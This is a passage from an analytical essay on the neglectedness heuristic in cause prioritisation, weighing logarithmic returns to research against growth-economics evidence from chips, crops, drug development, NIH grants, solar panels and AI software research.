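How much to favour the early case also depends on what others have already done about it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, but that specialists already prepare heavily for it and may be underrating work that takes five years or more to pay off. He puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord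 adds that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which can be a stronger reason for direct work now than the risk that slower projects finish too late. But if most specialists follow this reasoning, the early case becomes less neglected, which weakens the reason to join them.

### When the requirement keeps rising

So far, the amount of work a problem requires has been unknown but fixed. Some problems get harder while people work on them, because the thing they are trying to control grows or adapts. Suppose the required effort grows at a rate g and cumulative effort at a rate f. On the logarithmic scale, effort moves up by f each year while the whole box moves up by g, so effort covers only the difference:

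- Chance of success per year, judged at the outset = (f − g)/w

In the running example, where the box width is 13.8, the chance of success is 0.7% a year if cumulative effort grows at 10% a year and the requirement is fixed. If the requirement grows at 6% a year, the chance falls to 0.3%. If the requirement grows faster than effort, the chance is zero, because a field that hasn't already succeeded falls further behind every year.

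In Cotton-Barratt's model with other funders, an extra dollar can keep its value even as the chance of success falls. If effort is gaining on the requirement by 4% a year rather than 10%, a small addition to effort saves 2.5 times as much time, but the chance of success in a given year is 2.5 times lower, so the two effects cancel. A donor therefore shouldn't rate a problem lower merely because it is getting harder, provided that effort is growing faster than the requirement. Once the requirement grows faster, a small contribution to the field's usual work will almost certainly be wasted. Extra money then has to close the gap at once or make effort grow faster than the requirement, for instance by paying for better tools.

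Computer security has a well-documented race of this kind. The US standards agency NIST maintains a public database of software flaws, and its staff add details such as severity so organisations know what to fix first. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. The agency processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. In April 2026 it stopped trying to add details to every flaw and began prioritising the most critical ones.

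Vulnerability disclosures have since accelerated. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new ones in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

NIST's output grew faster in 2025 than submissions had grown on average, but the agency was too far behind to catch up in one good year. So a donor should compare the total effort so far with the total required so far, not just the latest growth rates. NIST's case is also simpler than the model, because NIST knows roughly how much work each flaw takes. A rise in disclosures doesn't prove that computers are becoming less safe, since defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. But attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 in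 the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

Past work can also lose its value. In farming, pests and diseases adapt, so some research only prevents yields from falling. *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* (Sparger, Heisey and colleagues, 2010) estimates that this kind of work rose from about 35% of US research on agricultural commodities in 1986 to 41% in 2008. In a field like this, a donor who counts old research at full value will overestimate how much useful work has accumulated, and so underestimate how neglected the problem is.

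### How long neglect lasts

Forecasts of future spending on a problem depend partly on why it is neglected today. One critic of the heuristic distinguishes neglect caused by a lack of empathy, as with animals or people in the far future, from neglect caused by poor reasoning about small or uncertain risks. The critic expects the second kind to be less stable, because people have an interest in correcting mistakes that could hurt them, and cites climate change and AI as threats that attracted more resources once they seemed more real.

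Suppose two problems have each received $1 billion and both have a deadline in ten years. People neglect the first because they don't care about those it harms, and its total funding grows by 3% a year to $1.3 billion. They neglect the second because they have misjudged the danger, and its total doubles every two years to $32 billion. The problems look equally neglected today, but a dollar that only adds to the total does about 24 times as much good on the first.

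The second problem may still offer the better opportunity to someone who can speed up the change of mind. If a campaign makes the growth start a year earlier, the total at the deadline will be about $45 billion instead of $32 billion. A donor would have to add $13 billion to achieve the same thing directly. The critic therefore suggests that advocacy and money have relatively more impact on problems with this shallower kind of neglect, which may need only an initial push, while problems with the deeper kind may always need people to work on them directly.

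This adds to Christiano's argument for causes that a donor values more than society does, because such causes are also less likely to become crowded before the donor's work produces results. But the critic's distinction is hard to apply in advance. Concern for animals or distant people can spread too, and climate change harms many people who live far away or haven't been born yet. I'd give more weight to how fast a field's budget has grown in recent years than to a theory about why it started small.

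## What growth economics says about returns to research

Whichever resources a donor counts, estimating the marginal return from a budget has so far relied on the logarithmic rule, and most of the support for that rule has been theoretical. Growth economists have spent decades fitting equations to data on research output. Their standard equation is closely related to the logarithmic model, but it makes marginal returns inversely proportional to resources only if the benefit of research depends on percentage gains.

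### The equation and its integral

A knowledge production function relates research effort to the growth of knowledge or productivity. The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual form in 1995. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the yield of a crop or the number of transistors on a chip, and let S be the research effort in a given year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple version:

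- Growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the technology improves. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain 2% annual growth forever, but if β is positive, the number needed keeps rising.

To compare this with the logarithmic model, we need A in terms of cumulative effort, z:

1. The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, so dA/dt = α · S · A^(1−β).
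2. Collecting the terms in A on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = α · S dt.
3. Integrating from a starting level A₀ gives A^β = A₀^β + αβz.

Once the field has done enough work for the starting level to stop mattering, A is proportional to z^(1/β), and ln A is (1/β) · ln z plus a constant. The next unit of effort then adds:

- 1/(βz) to ln A, which is a percentage gain
- an amount proportional to z^(1/β − 1) to A itself

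The first of these is the formula for a problem of unknown difficulty, 1/(zw), with β in place of the box width. Percentage gains therefore have logarithmic returns for every positive β. Absolute gains follow a power law, so as work accumulates they shrink if β is above 1, stay constant if β is exactly 1, and grow if β is below 1. In the last case, each percentage gain is harder to achieve than the one before, but the quantity it is a percentage of has grown even faster than the difficulty.

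The starting level matters for young fields because they build on methods from older ones, which are equivalent to some initial amount of work, z₀. The percentage gain from the next unit of work is then 1/(β(z₀ + z)). Suppose two new fields each start with the equivalent of $100 million of research, and a further $1 million has been spent on one and $10 million on the other. The percentage gain from the next dollar is only 9% larger in the more neglected field, whereas the simple rule would make it ten times larger. So differences in spending between very small fields may have little effect on the returns to further research if both build on the same large body of earlier work.

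### What Bloom and colleagues measured

In their 2020 paper, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending in each case by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divide the technology's growth rate by that number and see how the result changes over time. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews the cases, which include chips, crops, health, the whole US economy and thousands of public companies. In most of them, growth per researcher fell. The exceptions include cotton and wheat, where roughly constant research sustained constant growth in yields for long periods.

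If growth per researcher falls by 5% a year while A rises by 2% a year, β is 5/2, or 2.5. The paper's central estimate for the US economy is 3.1. The table uses more cautious estimates, based on the assumption that the wages of comparable researchers rose 1% a year faster than the measured wage, so that research effort grew more slowly. The last two columns apply the formula above, ignoring any inherited knowledge.

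| Case | Period | β | Level of A after cumulative effort doubles | Absolute gain from the next unit after the doubling, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 1.3 times | 0.66 times |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 32 times | 16 times |
| Semiconductor industry productivity | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 10 times | 5 times |
| Agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |
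| Agriculture, global research | 1980–2010 | 2.7 | 1.3 times | 0.65 times |
| Corn yields, narrow measure of research | 1969–2009 | 6.4 | 1.1 times | 0.56 times |
| Corn yields, broad measure of research | 1969–2009 | 3.8 | 1.2 times | 0.60 times |

If returns were logarithmic, every row would show 0.5 in the last column. The figure for corn is close to that. Returns in the economy as a whole clearly diminish in absolute terms, but less steeply than the heuristic implies. With the central β of 3.1, a hundredfold increase in cumulative effort divides the absolute gain from the next unit of effort by about 23.

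The two corn rows differ because the narrow measure counts only breeding and engineering better plants, while the broad one adds research on inputs such as pesticides and fertilisers. Research grew more than 20-fold by the narrow measure and about sixfold by the broad one, with no matching increase in yield growth. Anyone estimating β therefore has to decide which research counts, just as a donor counting spending has to decide which spending counts. Bloom and colleagues left out the price of light because of this problem. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and the team could not construct a series that covered all the relevant research.

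### Moore's law in percentages and in transistors

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows at roughly 35% a year. Over the 43 years from the early 1970s, the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose more than 18-fold, or about 6.7% a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives the β of 0.2.

This is the paper's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but the critic who modelled unseen merit drew the opposite conclusion from it. A chip at the end of the period had about a million times as many transistors as one at the start, so the latest doubling added about a million times as many as the first. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one added about 58,000 times as many transistors a year as a researcher in the early 1970s. If transistors are what we want, returns to research were far higher in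 the crowded field of the 2010s than in the neglected field of 1971.

DeLong's *Must-Read* (2017) made a similar objection to an earlier draft, which put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. By his count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times the original density. He found it odd to be surprised that this took 25 times as many people. He also doubted that exponential growth should be the default just because exponential models are easy to write down.

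The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also treats the choice of metric as central to the dispute. Clancy illustrates the issue with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have 10 and by 1% when they have 100, even though inventing a recipe has become no harder. In the equation, these cooks have a β of exactly 1.

Clancy offers two replies. The first is that in some growth models, a constant amount of real research resources produces a constant number of innovations, but those resources improve as the economy grows. Researchers get faster computers and better instruments, so the same number of researchers should sustain a constant growth rate, but the data contradict this. The second is that people care about the rate of progress because they are used to it. They expect computers to become twice as fast every few years, and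 keeping that up takes steadily more effort.

The first reply supports the paper as a test of growth theory, but neither reply helps a donor estimate how much good the next researcher would do. Being used to 35% growth doesn't show whether the millionth transistor is as valuable as the first or only a hundredth as valuable, and a donor needs to know which is closer to the truth.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, study Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measure its efficiency by how much less computing it needs to play equally well. By their conversion, each doubling of efficiency adds about 99 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, no matter how strong the program already is. A user who cares about rating points should therefore look at percentage gains in efficiency. If most uses of computing are like this, the benefit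 per researcher could have fallen even as transistors per researcher rose 58,000-fold.

### Which measure fits lives or risk

The critic was right that a donor should count lives saved and ignore percentages when measuring the final benefit, since the thousandth life matters as much as the first. But A is usually a technology, and its benefit depends on how people use it.

Suppose that A is the number of people a health programme can protect per dollar. If the programme has a fixed budget, it protects people in proportion to A, so absolute gains are what count. If it already reaches everyone at risk, a better technology only lowers the bill, which is proportional to 1/A. And if A is a country's income, many economists would value a 1% rise about equally at any level, so the benefit follows ln A. The table gives the change in the marginal benefit of research when cumulative effort rises tenfold:

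| Benefit grows with | β = 3.1 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (people protected on a fixed budget) | falls 4.8-fold | no change | rises 10,000-fold |
| ln A (income, valued by percentage) | falls 10-fold | falls 10-fold | falls 10-fold |
| A fall in 1/A (cost of protecting a fixed number of people) | falls 21-fold | falls 100-fold | falls 1,000,000-fold |

The growth equation matches the logarithmic model only in the middle row. In the top row, the heuristic exaggerates the advantage of neglected research or ranks fields in the wrong order, and in the bottom row it understates the advantage. A field can also move between rows. For example, a cheaper vaccine saves more lives while money for delivery is short, but mostly saves money once everyone is vaccinated.

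Risk often belongs in the bottom row. If doubling the quality of a safety technology halves the chance of a catastrophe, one more unit of research lowers that chance by p/(βz), where p is the remaining risk and z is cumulative research effort. The benefit of each additional unit falls faster than 1/z because p also shrinks. With a β of 3.1, a tenfold increase in z cuts p by only about half, so logarithmic returns are a fair approximation over that range. With a β of 0.2, most of the benefit comes very early.

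Forethought's model of effort that shifts the odds includes nothing that makes the shift smaller as spending grows. The growth equation could supply a reason for it to shrink. If each 1% improvement in a technology shifts the odds by the same proportion, the shift from one more unit of research is inversely proportional to cumulative effort. Whether technology affects a given risk this way depends on the risk, and can't be determined from estimates of β.

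For health, Bloom and colleagues use an absolute measure, comparing the years of life saved from a disease with the number of clinical trials or journal articles about it. Clancy notes that steady research sometimes brought steady or even rising gains, mostly before 1990, but that over the long run each additional year of life took more research. This is better evidence for a health donor than the transistor figures because it supports diminishing returns in the unit the donor cares about. However, counting trials can't separate the effect of research from other causes, such as less smoking.

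### Duplicated effort

The simple equation assumes that 200 researchers make twice as much progress in a year as 100. In practice they may run the same experiment without knowing it, or wait for the same result before they can continue. Jones's more general form allows for this with an exponent, λ:

- Growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 1, no effort is wasted. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only tenfold. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

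Cumulative effort alone then doesn't determine how far a field has got. With a λ of 0.5, 100 researcher-years produce 10 units of effective research (√100) if 100 people work for one year, but about 32 units (10 × √10) if ten people work for ten years.

A field that has always been crowded has wasted more of its past effort, so it has made less progress and has easier work left. The easier work offsets the disadvantage of current crowding, so the next researcher should not always choose the field with fewer people in it this year. If both fields have kept a constant size, the two effects cancel exactly, and the next unit of effort brings a percentage gain of λ/(βz) in either one.

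Annual effort matters separately from cumulative effort when it departs from the past pattern. Suppose a field has employed ten researchers for a century and suddenly hires 90 more. Its cumulative effort rises by only 10% that year, but with a λ of 0.5, one more researcher adds less than a third as much as before the surge. A donor who looked only at cumulative effort would miss this drop. During such a surge, it can be better to save money for the years afterward, provided the problem has no early deadline.

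*Estimating Idea Production* cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39, which means doubling the number of tests in a given period speeds up progress by about 31%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says λ is hard to estimate for a whole economy, because duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both appear as slower growth per researcher.

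The same work also considers a growth rate of θ · ln(S), where θ is a constant and S is the number of researchers this year. In this version, past discoveries don't make new ones harder, and one more researcher raises the growth rate by θ/S. The marginal return is again inversely proportional to resources, but only this year's researchers count as resources, not the field's past work. So a donor can accept that returns are logarithmic and still misjudge which field is more neglected, because an old field with few researchers left looks crowded by cumulative effort but neglected by annual effort.

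### How firm the estimates are

The estimates for the US economy are less certain than the table suggests. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%. When both series grow this steadily, almost any pair of values for λ and β fits well as long as their ratio is right. Erdil and colleagues therefore focus on the ratio, r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research. If effort grows at a constant rate, A is proportional to z^r, so absolute returns rise when r is above 1.

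Dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 0.27, and a more careful statistical model gives about 0.25, both close to the 0.32 that a β of 3.1 implies. But the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. *Estimating Idea Production* could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. So the data alone don't establish that ideas got harder to find. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that research drives productivity, which is reasonable but needs support from other evidence.

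In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to comparing a year's growth with that year's researchers. Their examples come from agriculture, where research adds to a stock of knowledge that can take years to have an effect and also loses value. If adapting pests would otherwise cut yields by 1% a year, measured growth of 2% reflects 3% of progress. As more research goes into preventing losses, measured growth per researcher falls, and the estimate of β is too high.

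Two recent studies of American firms point to rising returns at the research stage. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that patents per unit of research have increased, while firms' growth has declined after controlling for their patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because a change in patent law can raise their number without any change in research. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the marginal return to a firm's research rose sharply. It also finds evidence that new ideas increasingly make rivals' technologies obsolete.

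A firm profits from taking a rival's customers with a better product, but society gains only the improvement over the old one. Private returns to research can therefore rise while the total benefit per researcher stays flat or falls. A charity that wants a cure and doesn't care who finds it is interested in the total benefit per researcher.

Software research has produced higher estimates of r than the wider economy, with wide ranges:

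| Field | Returns to research (r) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical constraints (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Each figure except the one for chess comes from a single rate of improvement for the field and a count of people publishing on the subject, with a range that covers 90% of the probability. The chess data are much richer. For chess, the shortcut of dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate.

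### Research on AI software

Work on AI has drawn more attention to these numbers, because if r is above 1, AI systems that do their own research could improve faster and faster. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, with the underlying parameter uncertain by about a factor of ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes returns above 1 as plausible but the evidence as inconclusive. Both rely on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence about r.

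Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collect newer data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. One estimate of its growth in the main training stage is threefold a year, and another is 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. Estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

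If staff make up a third of research spending and computing the rest, research effort has grown about threefold a year. Efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year then gives an r of about 0.8, threefold growth gives about 1, and tenfold growth gives about 2.1. At an r of 1, each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency, so the percentage gain per unit falls in inverse proportion to resources. These estimates use the same shortcut that failed for chess. Also, nobody outside the companies knows how their research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI models as researchers.

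Unlike chips and corn, AI can also do some of the research that improves it. If better models raise research productivity enough, the growth rate rises with the level of technology even when the number of people and the amount of computing stay fixed. Past work would then increase the *percentage* gain from a human researcher, and the neglectedness heuristic would fail even on the measure most favorable to it.

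Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, to increase research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is about 9% per point, and they think it has been rising. They also say that such an acceleration could stay confined to tasks like optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check. If it did, someone who wants AI to help with other kinds of problems would see a much smaller return than they would expect from the efficiency figures.

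## What happened in crowded research fields

Growth economists mostly measure how fast a technology improves. A donor also needs to know whether the last money spent in a very heavily funded field achieved much less than the first.

### The data behind the logarithmic rule

Cotton-Barratt (2015) supported the "law of logarithmic returns" with data as well as theory. *Part 4* of the series on research points to drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the historical progress of research. The series overview, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, takes these examples to show only that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation.

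Some of these examples are more useful to a donor than others. Experience curves are another name for Wright's law, so they give logarithmic returns only if the benefit depends on percentage gains, as with the growth equation. Quality of life depends on so much besides research that even a perfect logarithmic curve would be a poor guide to what the next research grant would achieve.

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a principle of decreasing marginal returns to science, based partly on a law of logarithmic returns. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tests the principle on publication data from 19th-century mathematics and physics, and finds that it holds except in the early phases of each discipline. Cotton-Barratt gives the theory behind the law in *Areas of endeavour*, and also warns that this approximation can break down early in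 a field. This exception is awkward for the heuristic because the neglected fields it favors are often young.

Drug approvals are the best test of the four, because regulators count them and companies have reported their research spending for decades.

### A hundredfold fall in drug research

Drug companies produced about 100 times as many new drugs per billion dollars of research in 1950 as in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Scannell describes this trend in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, where "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved roughly 20–30 new drugs a year for most of this time, so nearly all of the fall came from higher spending.

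This is what the logarithmic rule predicts. A hundredfold rise over 60 years is growth of about 7.7% a year, or a doubling every nine years. If spending grows steadily at that rate, logarithmic returns should produce the same number of new drugs each year. At 25 approvals a year, each doubling of total spending produced about 225 new drugs, whether it happened in the 1950s or the 2000s.

Other explanations fit the same data equally well. If the number of new drugs depended only on discoveries in university biology, and companies raised their budgets just because their revenues were growing, approvals would still have stayed flat while spending rose. The extra spending would have achieved nothing. Or regulators could have demanded larger trials every decade, which would have raised the cost of a new drug even if the industry had stayed small.

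Scannell's main explanation is that new drugs have to compete with the industry's past successes. When a drug's patent expires, its price often drops by about 90%, but it works as well as before. Generic drugs made up a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat cheap and excellent old ones, so companies move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research has mostly failed. Scannell notes that this can happen even if ideas are no harder to find.

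Companies also lose their best research methods this way. Before testing a drug on patients, they test it on animals, cells or other models of the disease. Models that predicted patients' responses well, such as those for bacterial infections, led to good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, the models lost their commercial use, so the models still in use are disproportionately the bad ones. Scannell argues that a better model generally helps more than the ability to test tens or hundreds of times as many compounds. This would explain how new drugs became more expensive while DNA sequencing and chemical screening became much cheaper.

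Much of this pressure is commercial, which matters to donors. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, although nearly everyone involved thought the laboratory models behind them were inadequate. A company that pays for a better model can't keep rivals from using what it reveals, so companies invest too little in models and too much in new compounds. Better disease models are therefore neglected within a very crowded field, for a reason unrelated to how useful they would be to patients.

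The number of approvals is also an imperfect measure of benefit. The COVID-19 vaccines helped billions of people, while most new drugs are only slightly better than existing ones. Scannell adds that an FDA approval today isn't equivalent to one in the 1960s. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, but each new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases. The health benefits of new drugs may therefore have recovered less than the number of approvals.

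### Miscounted clinical trials

Researchers have also questioned the other half of the ratio, the effort that goes into each drug. In *Counting Clinical Trials*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2025) argue that recent evidence of falling productivity comes from a counting mistake. Bloom and colleagues counted papers that the US National Library of Medicine tagged as clinical trials. The library put that tag on 19,937 papers from 2005 but only 7,518 from 2006, apparently because it had started to use more specific tags. Many of the tagged papers are also reviews or discussions of other people's trials.

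Durvasula and colleagues trained language models to identify, from abstracts, papers that report a new trial of a drug in humans. When they checked the results against papers they had labelled by hand, about 82 of every 100 papers the models selected were real trials. The final set has about 152,000 papers from 2010 to 2022, and the number per year hardly changes, while the number of other papers citing trials nearly doubled. They also cite an analysis by Sertkaya and colleagues in which the cost of trials and of drug development stayed roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that productivity has been stable since 2010.

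This is a good reason to distrust claims that the decline is continuing, but it doesn't refute most of the hundredfold fall. Scannell's series measures spending, not trials, and its downward trend ended around 2010, when the new count begins. There is some doubt about the last decade of the fall, because Sertkaya and colleagues report stable costs and because many of the spending figures come from the industry's trade association.

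The correction also creates a problem for the logarithmic rule. Suppose total effort grew by 7.7% a year until 2010 and then stayed flat, as the trial counts and costs suggest. Cumulative effort would have been about 13 times annual effort in 2010 and about 25 times by 2022, so the rule predicts that approvals per year would fall by almost half. Instead they rose, slightly in the figures that Durvasula and colleagues use for 2005–2021 and much more in Scannell's, which include biological medicines.

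Scannell attributes the rise to new genetic methods, which made it easier to find patients who share the same disease mechanism and to build good models of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. If that is right, the field's gains after 2010 came more from a new set of problems it could solve than from moving further along an old curve. A donor who relied on cumulative spending would have expected a fall instead.

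### The average dollar and the next one

Scannell's ratio divides a year's approvals by a year's spending, so it averages over everything the industry paid for, from the most promising project to the least. Averages over a longer history can differ even more from the return on the next dollar.

Ledley and Cleary (2023), in *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, start from earlier findings that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $187 billion on research related to the 356 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, or about $525 million per drug. But we can't conclude that another $525 million would produce another drug. Some of the money paid for discoveries that many drugs depend on and that don't need to be made again. The figure also leaves out what companies spent, without which there might have been no drug.

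If returns are logarithmic, the average return on a field's past spending is ln(z/x) times the return on the next dollar, where z is the field's spending so far and x is the spending at which it starts to produce anything. That factor is 2.3 when the field has spent ten times x, and 13.8 when it has spent a million times x. So an old field can have an excellent record and still be a poor place for the next grant. If returns are increasing, the next dollar does better than the average one, so a field with a poor record may be a better opportunity than it looks.

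Pauly and Myers (2016), in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, try to separate average from marginal returns. They start from the economist David Ricardo's observation that when demand for food grows, farmers begin to use less fertile land, so the average harvest per acre falls even though nobody has become worse at farming. In the same way, an older and richer population makes it profitable to develop drugs that were previously too expensive to pursue.

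Pauly and Myers divided drugs into 16 groups. For each group, they predicted companies' research spending from the population's age and income and earlier NIH research, then compared the predictions with drug approvals between 1985 and 2013. When predicted spending rose by 10%, approvals rose by about 19%, and this response didn't noticeably change after 2000. But for the same spending, approvals in 2005–2008 were about 80% lower than in the late 1980s. They conclude that average productivity fell while marginal productivity did not.

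A donor could easily misread that conclusion, because its marginal measure is the *percentage* rise in approvals for a given percentage rise in spending. If 10% more spending still brings 19% more drugs, but the average dollar brings far fewer drugs than it used to, then the next dollar also brings fewer. In ITN terms, tractability held roughly steady while the marginal return fell, which is the pattern the heuristic depends on.

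The 19% is harder to reconcile with the heuristic, because anything above 10% means that returns increase as spending on a group of drugs grows. But the margin of error includes constant returns, and a simpler estimate using actual spending up to 2000 gives a rise of only 6%. Depending on which estimate is right, the next dollar did between 0.6 and 1.8 times as much as the average dollar that year. Pauly and Myers had no figures for each group's actual spending after 2000, so for the later results they assumed that companies kept responding to demand as before.

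### Crowded fields that kept paying off

The best evidence about what an extra dollar achieves in a crowded field comes from the NIH, the world's largest single funder of research. Its rules for awarding grants create something close to an experiment. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then fund applications in order of score until their budgets run out.

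Applications just below the funding cutoff are nearly as good as those just above it. By chance, some research areas get more of their borderline applications funded than expected. In cancer research on cell signalling, for example, three quarters might be funded when the expected share was half. The area then receives extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money between 1980 and 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two to three grants. The estimate is net of any private work that the public money displaced. Because it concerns grants near the cutoff, it is close to the effect of a slightly larger budget, which is what a donor wants to know.

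Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a donor who judged each disease separately would miss them. These spillovers help to explain how such a large field can stay productive. Basic research gives companies new projects to try and scientists new instruments, and the results can be useful in areas nobody had in mind. Novartis, for example, drew on decades of publicly funded work on gene mutation and cell signalling to develop the leukaemia drug Gleevec.

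More patents don't necessarily mean better health, and patents vary enormously in value. Returns may also have fallen even if the latest $10 million produced a good return, since the first $10 million might have produced far more, such as 50 patents.

Manufactured goods such as solar panels have a different reason to keep paying off, which is that each improvement reaches a larger market. Suppose that every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of a panel by 20%. If the world has made Q panels so far, one more lowers the cost by a proportion of about 0.32/Q, which is the familiar one-over-resources pattern. But if production grows at 25% a year, the world makes about Q/4 panels a year, and the saving applies to all of them:

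- First-year saving for other buyers, per dollar spent on panels ≈ (0.32/Q) × (Q/4) = $0.08

Q cancels, so the saving is 8 cents whether the world has made a thousand panels or a billion. Once production stops growing, Q no longer cancels, and the saving falls as cumulative production rises. So a crowded technology can remain a good investment while its market grows, then become a worse one even if the science hasn't changed.

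Research on AI software has yet another advantage, which is that the field's own products are becoming tools for its next round of research.

### More papers, slower change

A field can also become less productive because nobody has time to read everything in it. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers from many disciplines. They found that when a field publishes more papers, each new paper is less likely to become widely cited, and the most-cited papers keep their rank for longer. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with more than 50 years' experience, describes the result as an ossified field in which accepted ideas are harder to challenge.

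Some of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose a field replaces five of its leading papers each year. A new paper has a 1 in 200 chance of joining them if the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 1 in 2,000 if it publishes 10,000, even though ideas are changing at the same speed. The slower turnover among leading papers is stronger evidence, because a larger field should produce more papers good enough to displace them. Still, citations measure attention, and a leading paper may keep its place because it is correct.

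The number of papers is also an unreliable measure of a field's research effort. Durvasula and colleagues found that, among papers citing drug trials, the number tagged as reviews rose by 59% between 2013 and 2019, while the number of trials stayed flat. A field that publishes twice as many papers may be doing much less than twice as much original research. If so, Chu and Evans have better evidence about the effects of publishing more papers than about the effects of increasing funding.

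When researchers crowd around established topics, they can neglect good opportunities nearby. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* finds that scientists still neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with current technology. Possible reasons include a lack of earlier work to build on, difficulty getting grants and career risks for junior researchers, none of which means that the genes are unimportant. Human genetics is therefore another crowded field that a donor should divide into smaller areas before judging how neglected it is.

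### Why the surviving examples mislead

It is easy to find crowded fields that succeeded, because success attracts money. Suppose that 100 fields have equal funding, and each has a 10% chance of a breakthrough if its total spending doubles. Spending doubles in all of them, and ten succeed. Funders then give those ten much more money and stop funding the other 90. A historian who later compares the large fields with the small ones will find that every large field had a breakthrough and no small one did. Yet all 100 were equally promising when their spending doubled, and the size of a field had no effect on its success.

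A crowded field that fails is also easy to overlook, because its researchers move elsewhere and few people collect data on failed fields. NIH research, solar panels and AI are examples here because they succeeded, so they can show that crowded fields sometimes remain productive, but not how often they do.

Selection can also bias the evidence in the other direction. Scannell warns that drug companies attract attention after a success that is partly luck, and then tend to fall back towards the industry average. A study of famous companies will therefore find declining productivity even if the industry's productivity is constant. The same may be true of whole fields. Scannell dates the golden age of medical innovation to about 1940–1970, so a data series that begins in 1950 starts near a peak.

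To avoid these biases, researchers have to choose fields before anyone knows how they turned out, and use differences in funding that are unrelated to the fields' promise. The NIH windfalls meet the second condition, but an average across all research areas can't test the heuristic. The figure of 2.7 patents could mean 2.7 in every area, in which case prior funding would make no difference. It could also mean 4.9 in areas that had previously received $100 million and 0.49 in areas that had received $1 billion, if there were equally many of each. That tenfold drop is what the heuristic predicts.

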